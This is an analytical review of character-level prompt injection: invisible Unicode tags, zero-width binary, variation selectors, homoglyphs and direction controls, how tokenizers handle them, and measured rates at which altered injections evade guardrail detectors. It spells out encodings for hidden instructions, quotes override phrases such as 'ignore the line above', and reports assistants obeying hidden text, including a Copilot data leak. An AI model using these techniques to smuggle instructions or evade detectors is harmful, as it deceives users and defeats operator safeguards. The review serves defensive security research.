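# How effective character-level prompt injection is in chat, retrieval and coding agents

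## What character-level prompt injection is and how its success is counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the operator's or the user's. In character-level prompt injection, the attacker inserts, deletes, substitutes or reorders individual characters, or hides a message in characters that normally display as nothing. A filter may then fail to recognise an instruction, or a person may approve a document without seeing everything the model receives. Published success rates for such attacks range from under 10% to 100%, and studies often count different events as successes.

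### Injection and jailbreaking

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has to consult as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are instructions to follow and which are data to work on. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security flaws in language-model applications to this missing separation. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* gives a simple example. A translation app puts a request for a French translation before whatever the user types. The user types an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and the model prints the taunt.

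That injection is direct because the user typed it. An indirect injection sits in content the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a code file. A third party plants it, and NIST points out that it often harms the user.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user prompts a model to give output that its safety training should refuse. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, objected to. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test, by which an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text. Persuading a model to give forbidden advice when no such application is involved is therefore not prompt injection, whereas a job applicant who plants "rank this candidate first" in a CV is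 using it, even though no safety rule forbids ranking candidates.

NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks". Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that the boundary can be ambiguous, but they test the two separately. That seems right for comparing results, because a jailbreak has to overcome training against a kind of output, while an injection may ask for something ordinary.

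### Where the character level begins and ends

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number called a code point, such as U+0041 for the Latin capital A. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words or single bytes. A person sees only the rendered text, and many different sequences of code points can look identical when rendered.

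Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted the attacks that exploit this gap into four classes:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, sit between or inside words and take up no room on the screen.
- Homoglyphs are characters that look like others but have different code points, such as Cyrillic а and Latin a.
- Reorderings use control characters, which Unicode provides for mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English, to display letters in a different order from the stored one.
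- Deletions use characters such as the backspace to wipe a decoy letter from the display while leaving it in the data. They are harder to use in practice, because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard.

Many character-level attacks are visible. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a character-level attack is any scheme that inserts, modifies, swaps or removes a character, including ordinary misspellings and "H3110" for "Hello".

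Replacing whole words does not count as character-level prompt injection. NIST gives the example of replacing "steal" with "pilfer", which uses only normal characters and depends on the synonym. Some well-known attack programs use both kinds of edit. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), TextBugger chooses among five edits, four of which alter characters, while the fifth swaps in a word of similar meaning. A success rate for TextBugger as a whole is therefore not a character-level result.

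Encodings of the whole text are harder to classify. Base64 turns every three bytes of a message into four letters, digits or signs, so the encoded characters don't match the original ones one-to-one, and the result is visibly gibberish. NIST lists Base64 separately from character transformations, and *SoK* (2026), a recent catalogue of injection techniques, gives invisible characters and standard encodings separate entries. But *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) counts Base64 as character-level, grouping it with hexadecimal codes, rotation ciphers and spellings that replace letters with numbers.

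If character-level prompt injection has to work by changing single characters, the term includes replacing letters with numbers and excludes Base64. Rotation ciphers such as ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, are a borderline case because they change single characters but, much like Base64, require the model to decode a message. How a study classifies rotation ciphers matters less than whether it reports each technique separately, because an average over Base64 and homoglyphs doesn't show how well either works.

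### Three uses of altered characters

An attacker may disguise a visible instruction to get it past a detector, or guardrail, which is a separate classifier that labels text as malicious or benign before or after the main model handles it. A person can still read "ignore the line above" when it is written with accents, odd spacing or homoglyphs. The attacker hopes that the main model can too, and that the detector will not recognise it.

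Altered characters can also carry an instruction that nobody sees. Unicode contains a block of "tag" characters that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, and most programs don't display them. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a harmless example. Its file shows only a pair of square brackets in many browsers, but twelve tag characters between them spell out the blog's name. Tag messages belong at the character level, even though they rewrite the whole text as Base64 does, because they replace one character at a time and the characters themselves hide the message.

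In the remaining use, the attacker changes characters to shift a model's score or output, without adding any instruction. Boucher and colleagues replaced one Latin a in "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, and Google Translate's Russian output became the word for "father". *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to jailbreaks. It adds invisible variation selectors (characters meant to adjust the look of the preceding symbol) to a harmful question, which looks unchanged on screen.

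Disguising an instruction is mechanically score-shifting aimed at the detector. Getting an abusive post past a toxicity classifier only requires lowering its score, but a disguised injection succeeds only if another model also reads the mangled text and acts on it. Of the twelve techniques that Hackett and colleagues tried, ten leave the message visible in some form and two hide it, in tags or behind an emoji, so even an average over those twelve mixes two kinds of attack.

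### From spam filters to invisible instructions

Spammers and phishers used these tricks well before anyone attacked a chatbot with them. Boucher and colleagues trace a lookalike of paypal.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to July 2000. They also mention that in 2018 the developers of a spam filter discussed extortion emails containing zero-width characters.

Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, inserted zero-width characters into the negative words of hateful tweets and sent the tweets to twelve commercial language services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. In one case, Google Translate turned an English death threat into the Italian for "I love you".

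In the same year, Boucher and colleagues ran a broader test, using all four of their classes of change on five tasks and eight models. A search program tried changes in different places and kept the ones that did the most damage, judging only by the model's output, so it needed no access to the model's internals. A single change could significantly degrade vulnerable models, and three were enough to break most of them. One insult's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Invisible characters had no effect on several of the classifiers, though, probably because their software removed the characters before the model ran. The team also found that a Google search for "the meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none once the query contained 250 invisible characters. A publisher can use the same principle to hide a document from a search index while people can still read it.

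None of these experiments asked a model to follow an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates prompt injection to September 2022, and the security researcher Riley Goodside combined the two lines of work in a demonstration posted on Twitter on 11 January 2024. Ordinary-looking text pasted into ChatGPT contained an instruction in tag characters, and ChatGPT followed it by calling the image generator DALL-E. Within days, Johann Rehberger published a tool for writing and decoding such messages, described in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, and warned that they could be hidden in websites, PDFs and databases. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that Rehberger later used tag characters against Microsoft's Copilot assistant to extract data through hidden links.

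Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how Goodside's demonstration also started an argument over whether it was prompt injection. The doubt is understandable because the user pastes the text, as in a direct injection, but someone else may have written the hidden part, which would make the user the victim.

### Chat, retrieval and coding agents

In a chat assistant, the attacker is usually the user, who writes the hostile text, sees all of it and wants the result. Pasted text is the exception. Cisco notes that people copy ready-made prompts from public websites, where a stranger could add an invisible line. A plain assistant can do little except answer, so the harm is mostly in what it writes.

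A retrieval system searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a language model to answer from. A second, more precise model, called a reranker, often reorders the search results first. Here the attacker writes a document and doesn't need to prompt the model. NIST calls this capability "resource control" and calls the ability to type prompts "query access". The user may see only the finished answer, which a successful attack can falsify. An attack can also leak private material that the model was given alongside the document. Dropbox's *Don't you (forget NLP)* describes an experimental template for document questions that puts the company's rules, the document text and the user's question into one prompt.

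Coding agents are language models that read a code repository, edit files and run commands, with or without human approval. Anyone who can get text into the repository, or into something else the agent consults, can try an injection. A developer may inspect the file, but that doesn't help much if the editor doesn't display the injected characters. Rehberger made the same point about human review in general, noting that a person can forward or approve text without knowing what it contains. The possible damage is also larger, since an agent that follows the injected instructions can change software or execute a command.

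### A chain of four probabilities

For an injection that aims at an action, success in any of these settings requires four events in a row:

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(passes the detector, given delivery) × P(model obeys, given passage) × P(action is carried out, given obedience)

Delivery means that the hostile text reaches the system's input because the user sends it, the search retrieves it, or the agent opens the file containing it. If there is no detector, the second factor is 1. The experimenter must measure each factor on the texts that passed the previous step, because the steps may not be independent. Multiplying an evasion rate from one study by an obedience rate from another therefore gives only a guess at the overall success rate.

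As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker plants 1,000 pages in a collection, each with an instruction for the model to send a message through a connected tool. The instruction has two versions, one in plain text and one with altered characters.

| Stage | Plain text | Altered characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pages planted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delivered by the search | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
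| Passed the detector | 80 (20%) | 200 (100%) |
| Model obeyed | 40 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| Message sent | 10 (25%) | 5 (25%) |
| End-to-end success | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The altered pages have a perfect evasion rate, meaning the detector labelled every malicious text it received as benign. They still succeed only half as often as plain text, because the search finds them less often and the model interprets them less reliably. If the model obeyed the altered text as often as the plain text, 25 messages would go out, a success rate of 2.5%. Whether altering the characters helps the attacker here depends on the obedience rate, which a test of the detector alone does not measure.

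Hackett and colleagues report a 100% "attack success rate" for text hidden behind emoji, counting an attack as successful when the detector labels the text benign. They also checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they acknowledge that the effect of alteration needs more rigorous measurement. That effect could be large. Hidden text can evade a detector because the detector's software discards the hidden characters, but if the main model's software discards them too, the model never receives the instructions. An evasion rate should also be compared with the rate for unaltered injections, which Microsoft's detector missed about 41% of the time in the same study. It should be reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, because a detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero.

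Other studies measure different steps of an attack. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tests whether models follow any hidden instruction, including benign ones, so it measures obedience rather than harm. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) comes closer to measuring the full sequence. It records whether an email was retrieved, got past the defence, triggered a tool and completed the attack. The largest group, 49.66% of submissions, was emails that the system retrieved and then detected.

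Some collections of attacks show that the attacks are feasible but can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they leave out failed attempts. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), for example, assembled 479 pairs of harmless and injected agent runs, and kept only injected runs in which the attack had worked.

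## How altered characters become tokens

A detector and the model it protects each have their own tokenizer, and the two often follow different rules. The same altered string can therefore become two quite different lists of tokens, even if a person reading it notices nothing.

### From code points to tokens

Most text uses UTF-8, which encodes each code point as one to four bytes. Basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation take one byte each, Cyrillic letters two, the zero-width space (U+200B) three and Unicode tags four. In hexadecimal (base-16) notation, a capital R is the single byte 52, and its tag version is the four bytes F3 A0 81 92.

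A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, then groups the bytes. Most large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which documents a small model for the Ugandan language Luganda, describes a standard method. The vocabulary starts with all 256 possible byte values. A training program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which is 8,192 for the Luganda model. Common words tend to end up as single tokens. In GPT-2's tokenizer, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), "the" with a space before it is token 262, while "Tokenization" takes two tokens.

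Since every byte is in the vocabulary, this kind of tokenizer can represent any string. A three-byte character needs two merges to become one token, as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) points out, and by the same logic a four-byte character needs three. If a character is too rare for the tokenizer to have learned those merges, it stays split into several tokens, often single bytes.

Models do encounter such pieces in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that stray bytes from outside the basic Latin range make up about 0.2% of the tokens for Qwen3.8. Each occurs 10 million to 100 million times per trillion training tokens, mostly because of emoji, control characters and rare scripts. That estimate covers individual bytes, and the particular sequence that spells a tag may be far less common.

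Many tokenizers also cut the text by a fixed pattern before any merging, and merges can't cross the cuts. The pattern for GPT-4-type tokenizers, which appears in source code on Docs.rs, keeps a run of letters together with at most one preceding character that is neither a letter nor a digit, such as a space. Digits form groups of up to three. Applied to the word "VIOLET" after some harmless changes, the pattern gives these pieces:

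| Change | Displayed as | Pieces after the first cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | VIOLET | VIOLET |
| Zero-width space after the I | VIOLET | VI / [U+200B]OLET |
| Cyrillic О (U+041E) for Latin O | VIОLET | VIОLET |
| Zero for O | VI0LET | VI / 0 / LET |
| Spaces between the letters | V I O L E T | V / [space]I / [space]O / [space]L / [space]E / [space]T |
| Right-to-left override, then the letters in reverse | VIOLET | [U+202E]TELOIV |

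### Four families of altered characters

An invisible character inside a word splits it, as in the table, and Unicode has many such characters. Pajola and Conti identified 24 zero-width characters for their attack on commercial language services. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, checked all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found 130 that left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. They wanted invisible marks that would show whether someone had trained a model on a given document, and they warn that a character invisible in one program may show up in another. The 130 don't include the 256 variation selectors, which Unicode classes elsewhere.

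A homoglyph instead splits the word at the merging stage. Cyrillic О counts as a letter, so the pattern leaves the word in one piece, but the tokenizer learned to merge the neighbouring Latin letters with the single byte of Latin O, not the two bytes of Cyrillic О. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of such lookalikes. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tested GPT models on altered source code, separates the characters that fonts are meant to draw identically from the larger set that people merely confuse. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a finding by Creo and colleagues that changing 10% of the characters alters the tokenization 70% of the time.

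The same family includes variants that are easy to read but clearly different from ordinary type. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024) lists two dozen alternative Latin alphabets, among them fullwidth letters (from U+FF21), mathematical bold letters (from U+1D400) and letters in circles or boxes. The other uses of these characters can mislead a model. When Daniel and Pal wrote "Can you understand me" in the hollow letters that mathematicians use for sets of numbers, Llama 2 treated it as a question about linear algebra. Phi-3 Mini interpreted regional indicator letters, which combine to form flag emoji, as a list of countries. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku could already read many of the alphabets in 2024, so these failures are best treated as historical.

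Visible edits, such as typos, extra spaces and digits in place of letters, use only common one-byte characters, so they change only how the tokenizer groups characters into tokens. Some misspellings don't change even the grouping. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on web text with many instances of "teh" is likely to have a token for it.

Altıntaş and colleagues also measured how much these changes affect accuracy. They trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers and gave them easy multiple-choice completions, such as naming the capital of France, before and after altering the text. On average, the models lost 15% of their original accuracy on English text with noise, a category that mixes typos, spacing errors, scanning errors and homoglyphs, and 53% on text in styled Unicode letters. The models have only about one billion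 parameters each, so the figures are more useful for comparing alterations than for predicting what a current assistant can read. However, the team found only modest improvements in the larger, commercial-scale models it tried.

The right-to-left override (U+202E) is a direction control that makes software display the characters after it from right to left, so the stored letters TELOIV appear as VIOLET. The tokenizer processes the characters in their stored order, so it produces tokens for TELOIV plus the control character. Because the override only reorders letters, the displayed and stored text are anagrams. This makes it hard to hide one sentence under an unrelated one, but much easier to scramble the stored copy of a sentence that people can read.

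### "Reply VIOLET" in two hidden encodings

*Reverse CAPTCHA* uses the instruction "Reply VIOLET", which has twelve characters including the space, to illustrate two ways of writing invisible text.

Zero-width binary encodes each character as eight binary digits, using the zero-width space (U+200B) for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) for 1. The letter R has the code 82, or 01010010 in binary, so it becomes eight invisible characters. The whole 12-character instruction needs 96 invisible characters.

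Unicode tags need one character per letter. The writer adds U+E0000 to each code point, which turns R (U+0052) into U+E0052 and gives twelve characters in all. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, the tag block began as invisible markers for the language of a text. Some emoji sequences now use tags.

The number of tokens depends on which merges a tokenizer has learned. Li and colleagues inserted each of their 130 invisible characters after a letter A and counted the extra tokens in ten tokenizers. In GPT-4's tokenizer, 106 of the characters added three tokens and none added more. The 97 tags make up most of the set, so the instruction's twelve tags should add about 36 tokens. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, 64 characters added four tokens. The half of the tag block that holds the letters, from U+E0040 upwards, has exactly 64 tags, so the eleven letters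 probably add four tokens each and the space three, for a total of 47. In Mistral's tokenizer, 105 of the characters added four tokens, so the instruction would take 48.

Altıntaş and colleagues list the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 as having tokens for zero-width characters. At one token per character, the instruction in zero-width binary takes 96 tokens. It may take somewhat fewer, because the fixed pattern does not split the 96 characters and a tokenizer can merge neighbours that often occur together. ByT5, which works directly on bytes, would need 288 tokens, one per byte.

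| Version of "Reply VIOLET" | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode tags | 12 | 48 | 36 (GPT-4), 47 (GPT-4o), 48 (Mistral, ByT5) |
| Zero-width binary | 96 | 288 | about 96 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3), 288 (ByT5) |

The binary version is eight times as long in characters but produces only about twice as many tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Either version would be a tiny fraction of a long document.

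A model has to learn from its training data which letter each tag character stands for, because the tag's bytes do not include the letter's own byte. The tag for R, for example, is F3 A0 81 92, while the byte for R is 52. Cisco repeats an explanation that is too loose, in which the tokenizer splits each tag into a tag marker and the ordinary character. The correspondence is still very regular, since the first three bytes are the same for every letter and the last is the letter's own code plus 64. Reading tags is therefore like solving a simple substitution cipher, whereas zero-width binary requires the model to assemble each letter from eight separate digits.

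Models differ in which of the two encodings they can decode. *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may merge tags while keeping zero-width characters distinct, but Li and colleagues' counts don't support merging in GPT-4o, whose tokenizer breaks tags into several pieces.

Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes a third encoding, in which each variation selector stands for one byte. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible byte value, so they can encode any file. Encoding "Reply VIOLET" would take twelve selectors.

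*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* reports how six tokenizers split all 256 selectors. In the tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 92.19% of the selectors take four tokens. The share is 93.75% for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral, which matches the 240 selectors that are four bytes long. The other sixteen selectors are older, are three bytes long and usually take fewer tokens. One of them is a single token in GPT-4's tokenizer. It is presumably the selector that turns a plain symbol into a coloured emoji, since that one is common in ordinary messages.

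For Llama 3.1, the paper reports three tokens for 91.02% of the selectors. The correct count is probably four. In the paper's GPT-4 examples, the four tokens correspond to the four UTF-8 bytes, starting with token 175 for the byte F3. The Llama 3.1 examples lack token 175 and start with the token for the next byte, A0. A tokenizer that falls back on bytes can't drop a byte, so the authors most likely left out the first token when they compiled the list.

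These blocks limit what an attacker can do with variation selectors. All 240 four-byte selectors begin with the same two bytes, and replacing a selector changes its tokens as a block, so the attacker can't adjust tokens one at a time. The jailbreaks in the paper compensate with length, adding 800 selectors (roughly 3,200 invisible tokens) to a question for three of the four target models.

### Why a detector and a model read one string differently

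Many detectors are small classifiers with older tokenizers. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that developers often adapt for classification, uses a tokenization method called WordPiece. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the multilingual BERT tokenizer removes zero-width characters or converts them to standard equivalents, and it replaces anything outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. The tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 keep zero-width characters and represent anything outside their vocabularies as bytes.

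A tokenizer that deletes zero-width characters can help or hurt the detector. It helps when an attacker puts zero-width spaces inside the visible words "ignore the line above", because the classifier then receives the plain instruction. It hurts when the attacker writes the whole instruction in zero-width characters, because the classifier then receives only the harmless text around it. The tokenizer may not delete Unicode tag characters, so they should be checked separately.

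An "unknown" token shows that text was present but doesn't preserve what it was. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes this effect on a BERT classifier that matched claims with evidence. Homoglyphs, invisible characters and direction controls became "unknown" tokens or the wrong word pieces. The attack program searched for the most damaging changes, which were often to names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

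Token counts can hide this loss. Li and colleagues found that the tokenizer of T5-small, another Google model, produced one token for each of 124 invisible characters and ignored the remaining six. They treat the 124 as recognised, but it is more likely that most of them share the "unknown" token, since T5's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and, as Altıntaş and colleagues mention, can't represent curly braces. In that case, the model would receive the same token for twelve different tags.

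A detector can also miss a word when the text contains no unusual characters. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) added letters to words so that a classifier no longer flagged the text but its intended target could still understand it. The attack worked on classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not on those with Unigram tokenizers. Security Boulevard's *Novel TokenBreak Attack Method Can Bypass LLM Security Features* (2025) quotes the team's explanation that Unigram still produces "instructions" as its own token after the change, while BPE and WordPiece split the word.

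The difference comes from how each method splits words. WordPiece starts at the left and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, so one extra letter at the front can shift every later split. BPE applies its learned merges in a fixed order, and an early merge between the extra letter and its neighbour can block the merges that would have rebuilt the word. Unigram compares complete ways of splitting the word and picks the most probable, which lets it separate the extra letter from the word. Attackers have found other character edits that work against Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector with a Unigram tokenizer, so Unigram isn't safe in general.

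The main model also receives the broken words, but it can often work out the originals. It has usually processed far more text than a detector, including misspellings and odd typography, and it can use the surrounding words. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of how to make exam questions harder for chatbots, found that the most popular models could often identify a homoglyph and restore the original character. The authors had to ask the models about one candidate after another until they found some that the models failed to identify. One was a lookalike of the digit 7 that Gemini didn't recognise, and exceptions like this make the recovery unreliable.

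A detector with a modern tokenizer may miss an instruction even when the tokenizer keeps every character. The tokenizer of RoBERTa, a common base for classifiers, kept all 130 invisible characters that Li and colleagues tried. A classifier built on it receives a hidden message in full, but may not have learned that those byte sequences matter if its training examples contained no such messages.

### What display, copying and file extraction keep

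Altered characters can affect the model only if they reach the tokenizer, and software along the way may drop them. Displaying text usually doesn't change what is stored. According to the Unicode standard for emoji, quoted by Embrace The Red, software that doesn't recognize tag characters will display them as invisible and leave neighbouring characters unaffected. Copying and pasting generally preserves the invisible characters.

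Li and colleagues could copy all 130 invisible characters back from posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. In the page source, which is what an automated scraper reads, Reddit replaced all of them with escape codes and LinkedIn replaced 105. A program can decode these, but a model that receives the raw source gets the visible codes instead of the characters. The blogging software WordPress appears to remove tags from the text it stores, according to Language Log. Dilworth cites a write-up of StegCloak, a tool for hiding messages, in which only the zero-width joiner and non-joiner remained usable after various platforms had blocked the rest.

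Dilworth puts the zero-width character after a word's first letter because software often trims stray characters from the beginning and end.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested altered messages sent over ordinary SMS and its successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs both arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

PDFs preserve altered characters much less reliably. Li and colleagues created a PDF with one common software library and extracted its text with another. With the font DejaVu Sans, 20 of the 130 characters survived, and with Helvetica only two did. Copying from a PDF viewer recovered 20 characters in Evince and Gmail, 19 in Chrome, six in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. Whether an instruction hidden this way survives therefore depends on the font and on the program that reads the file. Scanning a printed page, or running text recognition on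 a screenshot, removes invisible characters because the software reads only the image. It also tends to turn a convincing homoglyph back into the ordinary letter.

The last step before the model is the chat page or program that passes text to it. Li and colleagues put each of 130 characters between an A and a B and asked three free chatbots to repeat the text exactly. DeepSeek reproduced all 130 from typed input and from an uploaded text file. Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all of them from typed input but returned escape codes for the file. ChatGPT reproduced 32 from typed input and 33 from the file. They attribute the ChatGPT result to filtering, but the test can't show where the characters disappeared. The page may have removed them before the model ran, the page may have removed them from the answer, or the model may have received them and failed to copy them. In the last two cases, a hidden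 instruction could still have reached the model.

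## Getting past the detector in front of the model

A detector is easy to query and returns a clear label, so researchers have measured this step of an attack more often than the later ones. In 2025, Hackett and colleagues at Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard compared techniques in detail by placing six detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They rewrote each of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve ways and recorded how often the detectors labelled the results benign.

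### Twelve techniques, six detectors

Four of the detectors are small language models fine-tuned as classifiers: versions 1 and 2 of Protect AI's injection detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, and Vijil's detector. Nvidia's NeMo Guard converts the text into a numerical summary and classifies it with a random forest, an older method in which many decision trees vote. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield is a commercial service that gives outsiders only a label, while the other five also provide a confidence score. Protect AI v2 isn't meant to catch jailbreaks, and NeMo Guard detects only jailbreaks, so five detectors were tested on each type of attack.

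The table gives evasion rates averaged over those five. The first row is the average share that the detectors missed when the text was unaltered, calculated from the paper's separate list of detection rates.

| Technique | What happens to "Hello" | Injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hello | 23.9% | 4.9% |
| Emoji smuggling | Hidden in variation selectors after an emoji | 100% | 100% |
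| Unicode tags | Hidden in tag characters | 90.15% | 81.79% |
| Numbers | H3110 | 81.18% | 94.62% |
| Bidirectional text | olleH | 78.69% | 99.23% |
| Upside-down text | Inverted letters in reverse order | 63.54% | 100% |
| Deletion | Hlo | 26.82% | 7.95% |

Accents, homoglyphs, zero-width characters, underlines and full-width letters had average rates between 44% and 76%. Deletion, which here means removing letters at random rather than the backspace trick that Boucher and colleagues described, had almost no effect. Its rate was only about three points higher than the rate for unaltered text for both types of attack.

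### Subtracting what the detectors already missed

The same correction changes the comparison between detectors. Each "altered" figure below is an average over the twelve techniques.

| Detector | Injections missed: unaltered → altered | Change in points | Jailbreaks missed: unaltered → altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.92% → 87.95% | +87 | 0% → 91.67% | +92 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% → 70.44% | +70 | 0% → 73.08% | +73 |
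| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% → 71.98% | +31 | 10.26% → 60.15% | +50 |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.69% → 77.32% | +16 | 1.29% → 51.39% | +50 |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.85% → 20.26% | +4 | not tested | |
| NeMo Guard | not tested | | 12.83% → 72.54% | +60 |

Altered injections evaded the Azure and Meta detectors at almost the same rate, but altering the characters made more difference to Meta's. Meta's detector caught nearly every unaltered injection and missed most of the altered ones, whereas Azure's already missed about two in five unaltered injections.

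The changes for injections are approximate, because the two figures in each pair probably come from different samples. Hackett and colleagues began with 650 malicious prompts and dropped the ones they considered jailbreaks, which left 476. But Azure's published detection rate on unaltered injections, 58.92%, equals 383 out of 650, and no whole number out of 476 gives that percentage. The rates for the other four detectors also fit 650. The baselines therefore appear to include the 174 prompts that the team left out of the main test.

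This matters most for Azure, which missed 267 of the 650 unaltered prompts. Depending on how many of those were among the 174, it missed between 20% and 56% of the remaining 476, and altering the characters raised its miss rate by 16 to 52 percentage points. Protect AI v2's miss rate could have fallen by one point or risen by as much as 20. Meta's detector missed one unaltered prompt and Vijil's missed six, so their miss rates rose sharply whichever sample is used. The jailbreak baselines are all consistent with the stated 78 prompts.

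Protect AI v2's results also varied widely between techniques, despite its low average. Emoji smuggling got past it every time. Unicode tags averaged 90.15% across the five detectors, so they must have got past v2 at least half the time, even if they always got past the other four. The ten techniques that keep the message visible therefore averaged less than 10% against v2, which is lower than its published miss rate of 16% for unaltered injections. Visible alterations may thus have made v2 slightly more likely to flag an attack. Perhaps it treats strange typography as suspicious in itself, in which case it would also flag harmless text that contains it. The experiment can't settle this because it used only malicious prompts.

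### Whether the altered prompt still works

Hackett and colleagues did not publish how often their altered prompts succeeded against the model behind the detector. *Bypassing LLM guardrails* (2025), a summary of the research by the company Mindgard, states that the altered text "still conveys the same meaning to the underlying LLM", but it gives no measurement of this either.

The claim is more plausible for some techniques than for others. Adding accents to a word's vowels removes almost no information. The number technique turns both "a" and "h" into 4 and both "i" and "l" into 1, so "hail" and "hall" both become 4411, and the main model has to work out the intended word from context. The claim is even less plausible for hidden text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, models without tools followed invisible instructions at most 17% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which Hackett and colleagues had placed behind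 their detectors, complied only 0.9% of the time across all the hidden encodings, even with tools. However, the two studies used different prompts, so this isn't the success rate of Hackett's hidden messages.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested what happens after a detector misses an attack. The study placed 210 injections at the end of emails and tables and scored them with Protect AI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's detector. It then asked two small open Qwen2.5 models to summarize the same documents. An attack counted as successful if the model carried out the injected instruction instead.

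About 41% of the attacks succeeded on one model and 43% on the other. For Protect AI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, attacks the detector missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, and those it caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The attacks these two detectors missed were therefore about as effective as the ones they caught. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught only eleven of the 210 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

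None of Biswas's 210 attacks is character-level, so this result doesn't show whether Hackett's altered prompts remained fully effective. Category names such as "Emoji Substitution", "Reverse Text" and "Base Encoding" describe the output that the attacker wants from the model, and the instructions themselves are in ordinary language. A detector can miss such an instruction for reasons unrelated to whether the main model can interpret it. Altering characters to evade the detector, however, can also make the instruction unreadable to the main model.

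A further experiment by Biswas does show such a trade-off, although it changed words rather than characters. A language model paraphrased each of 91 of the injections four ways, and a program kept the version that the detector scored as least suspicious. The evasion rate against the larger Prompt Guard 2 rose from 59% to 99%, but the success rate on the smaller Qwen model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%, because text that the detector scored as innocuous was also a weaker instruction.

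Paraphrasing may even have lowered the attacker's overall success rate. Of the full set of 210 original attacks, 23% both got past that detector and worked on that model, compared with 15.4% of the 91 paraphrased attacks. For Protect AI v2, the figures are 29% and 16.5%. The samples differ and the margins of error overlap, so this effect isn't certain.

### Changing a few words instead of the whole prompt

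Each of Hackett's twelve techniques applies one change throughout a prompt, regardless of how the detector works. The team also tried eight programs that estimate which words influence the detector most, alter those words and check the detector's label again. Five replace whole words, two alter only characters, and TextBugger does both.

Deep Word Bug and Pruthi, the two programs that alter only characters, got 64% and 62% of injections past Azure, roughly 20 percentage points above its approximate baseline. They were much less effective with jailbreaks. Of the 78 jailbreaks, eight passed unaltered, twelve passed when altered by Deep Word Bug, and eleven passed when altered by Pruthi. Hackett and colleagues attribute the difference to the jailbreaks' length and complexity, since a few misspelled words make up a smaller part of a long prompt.

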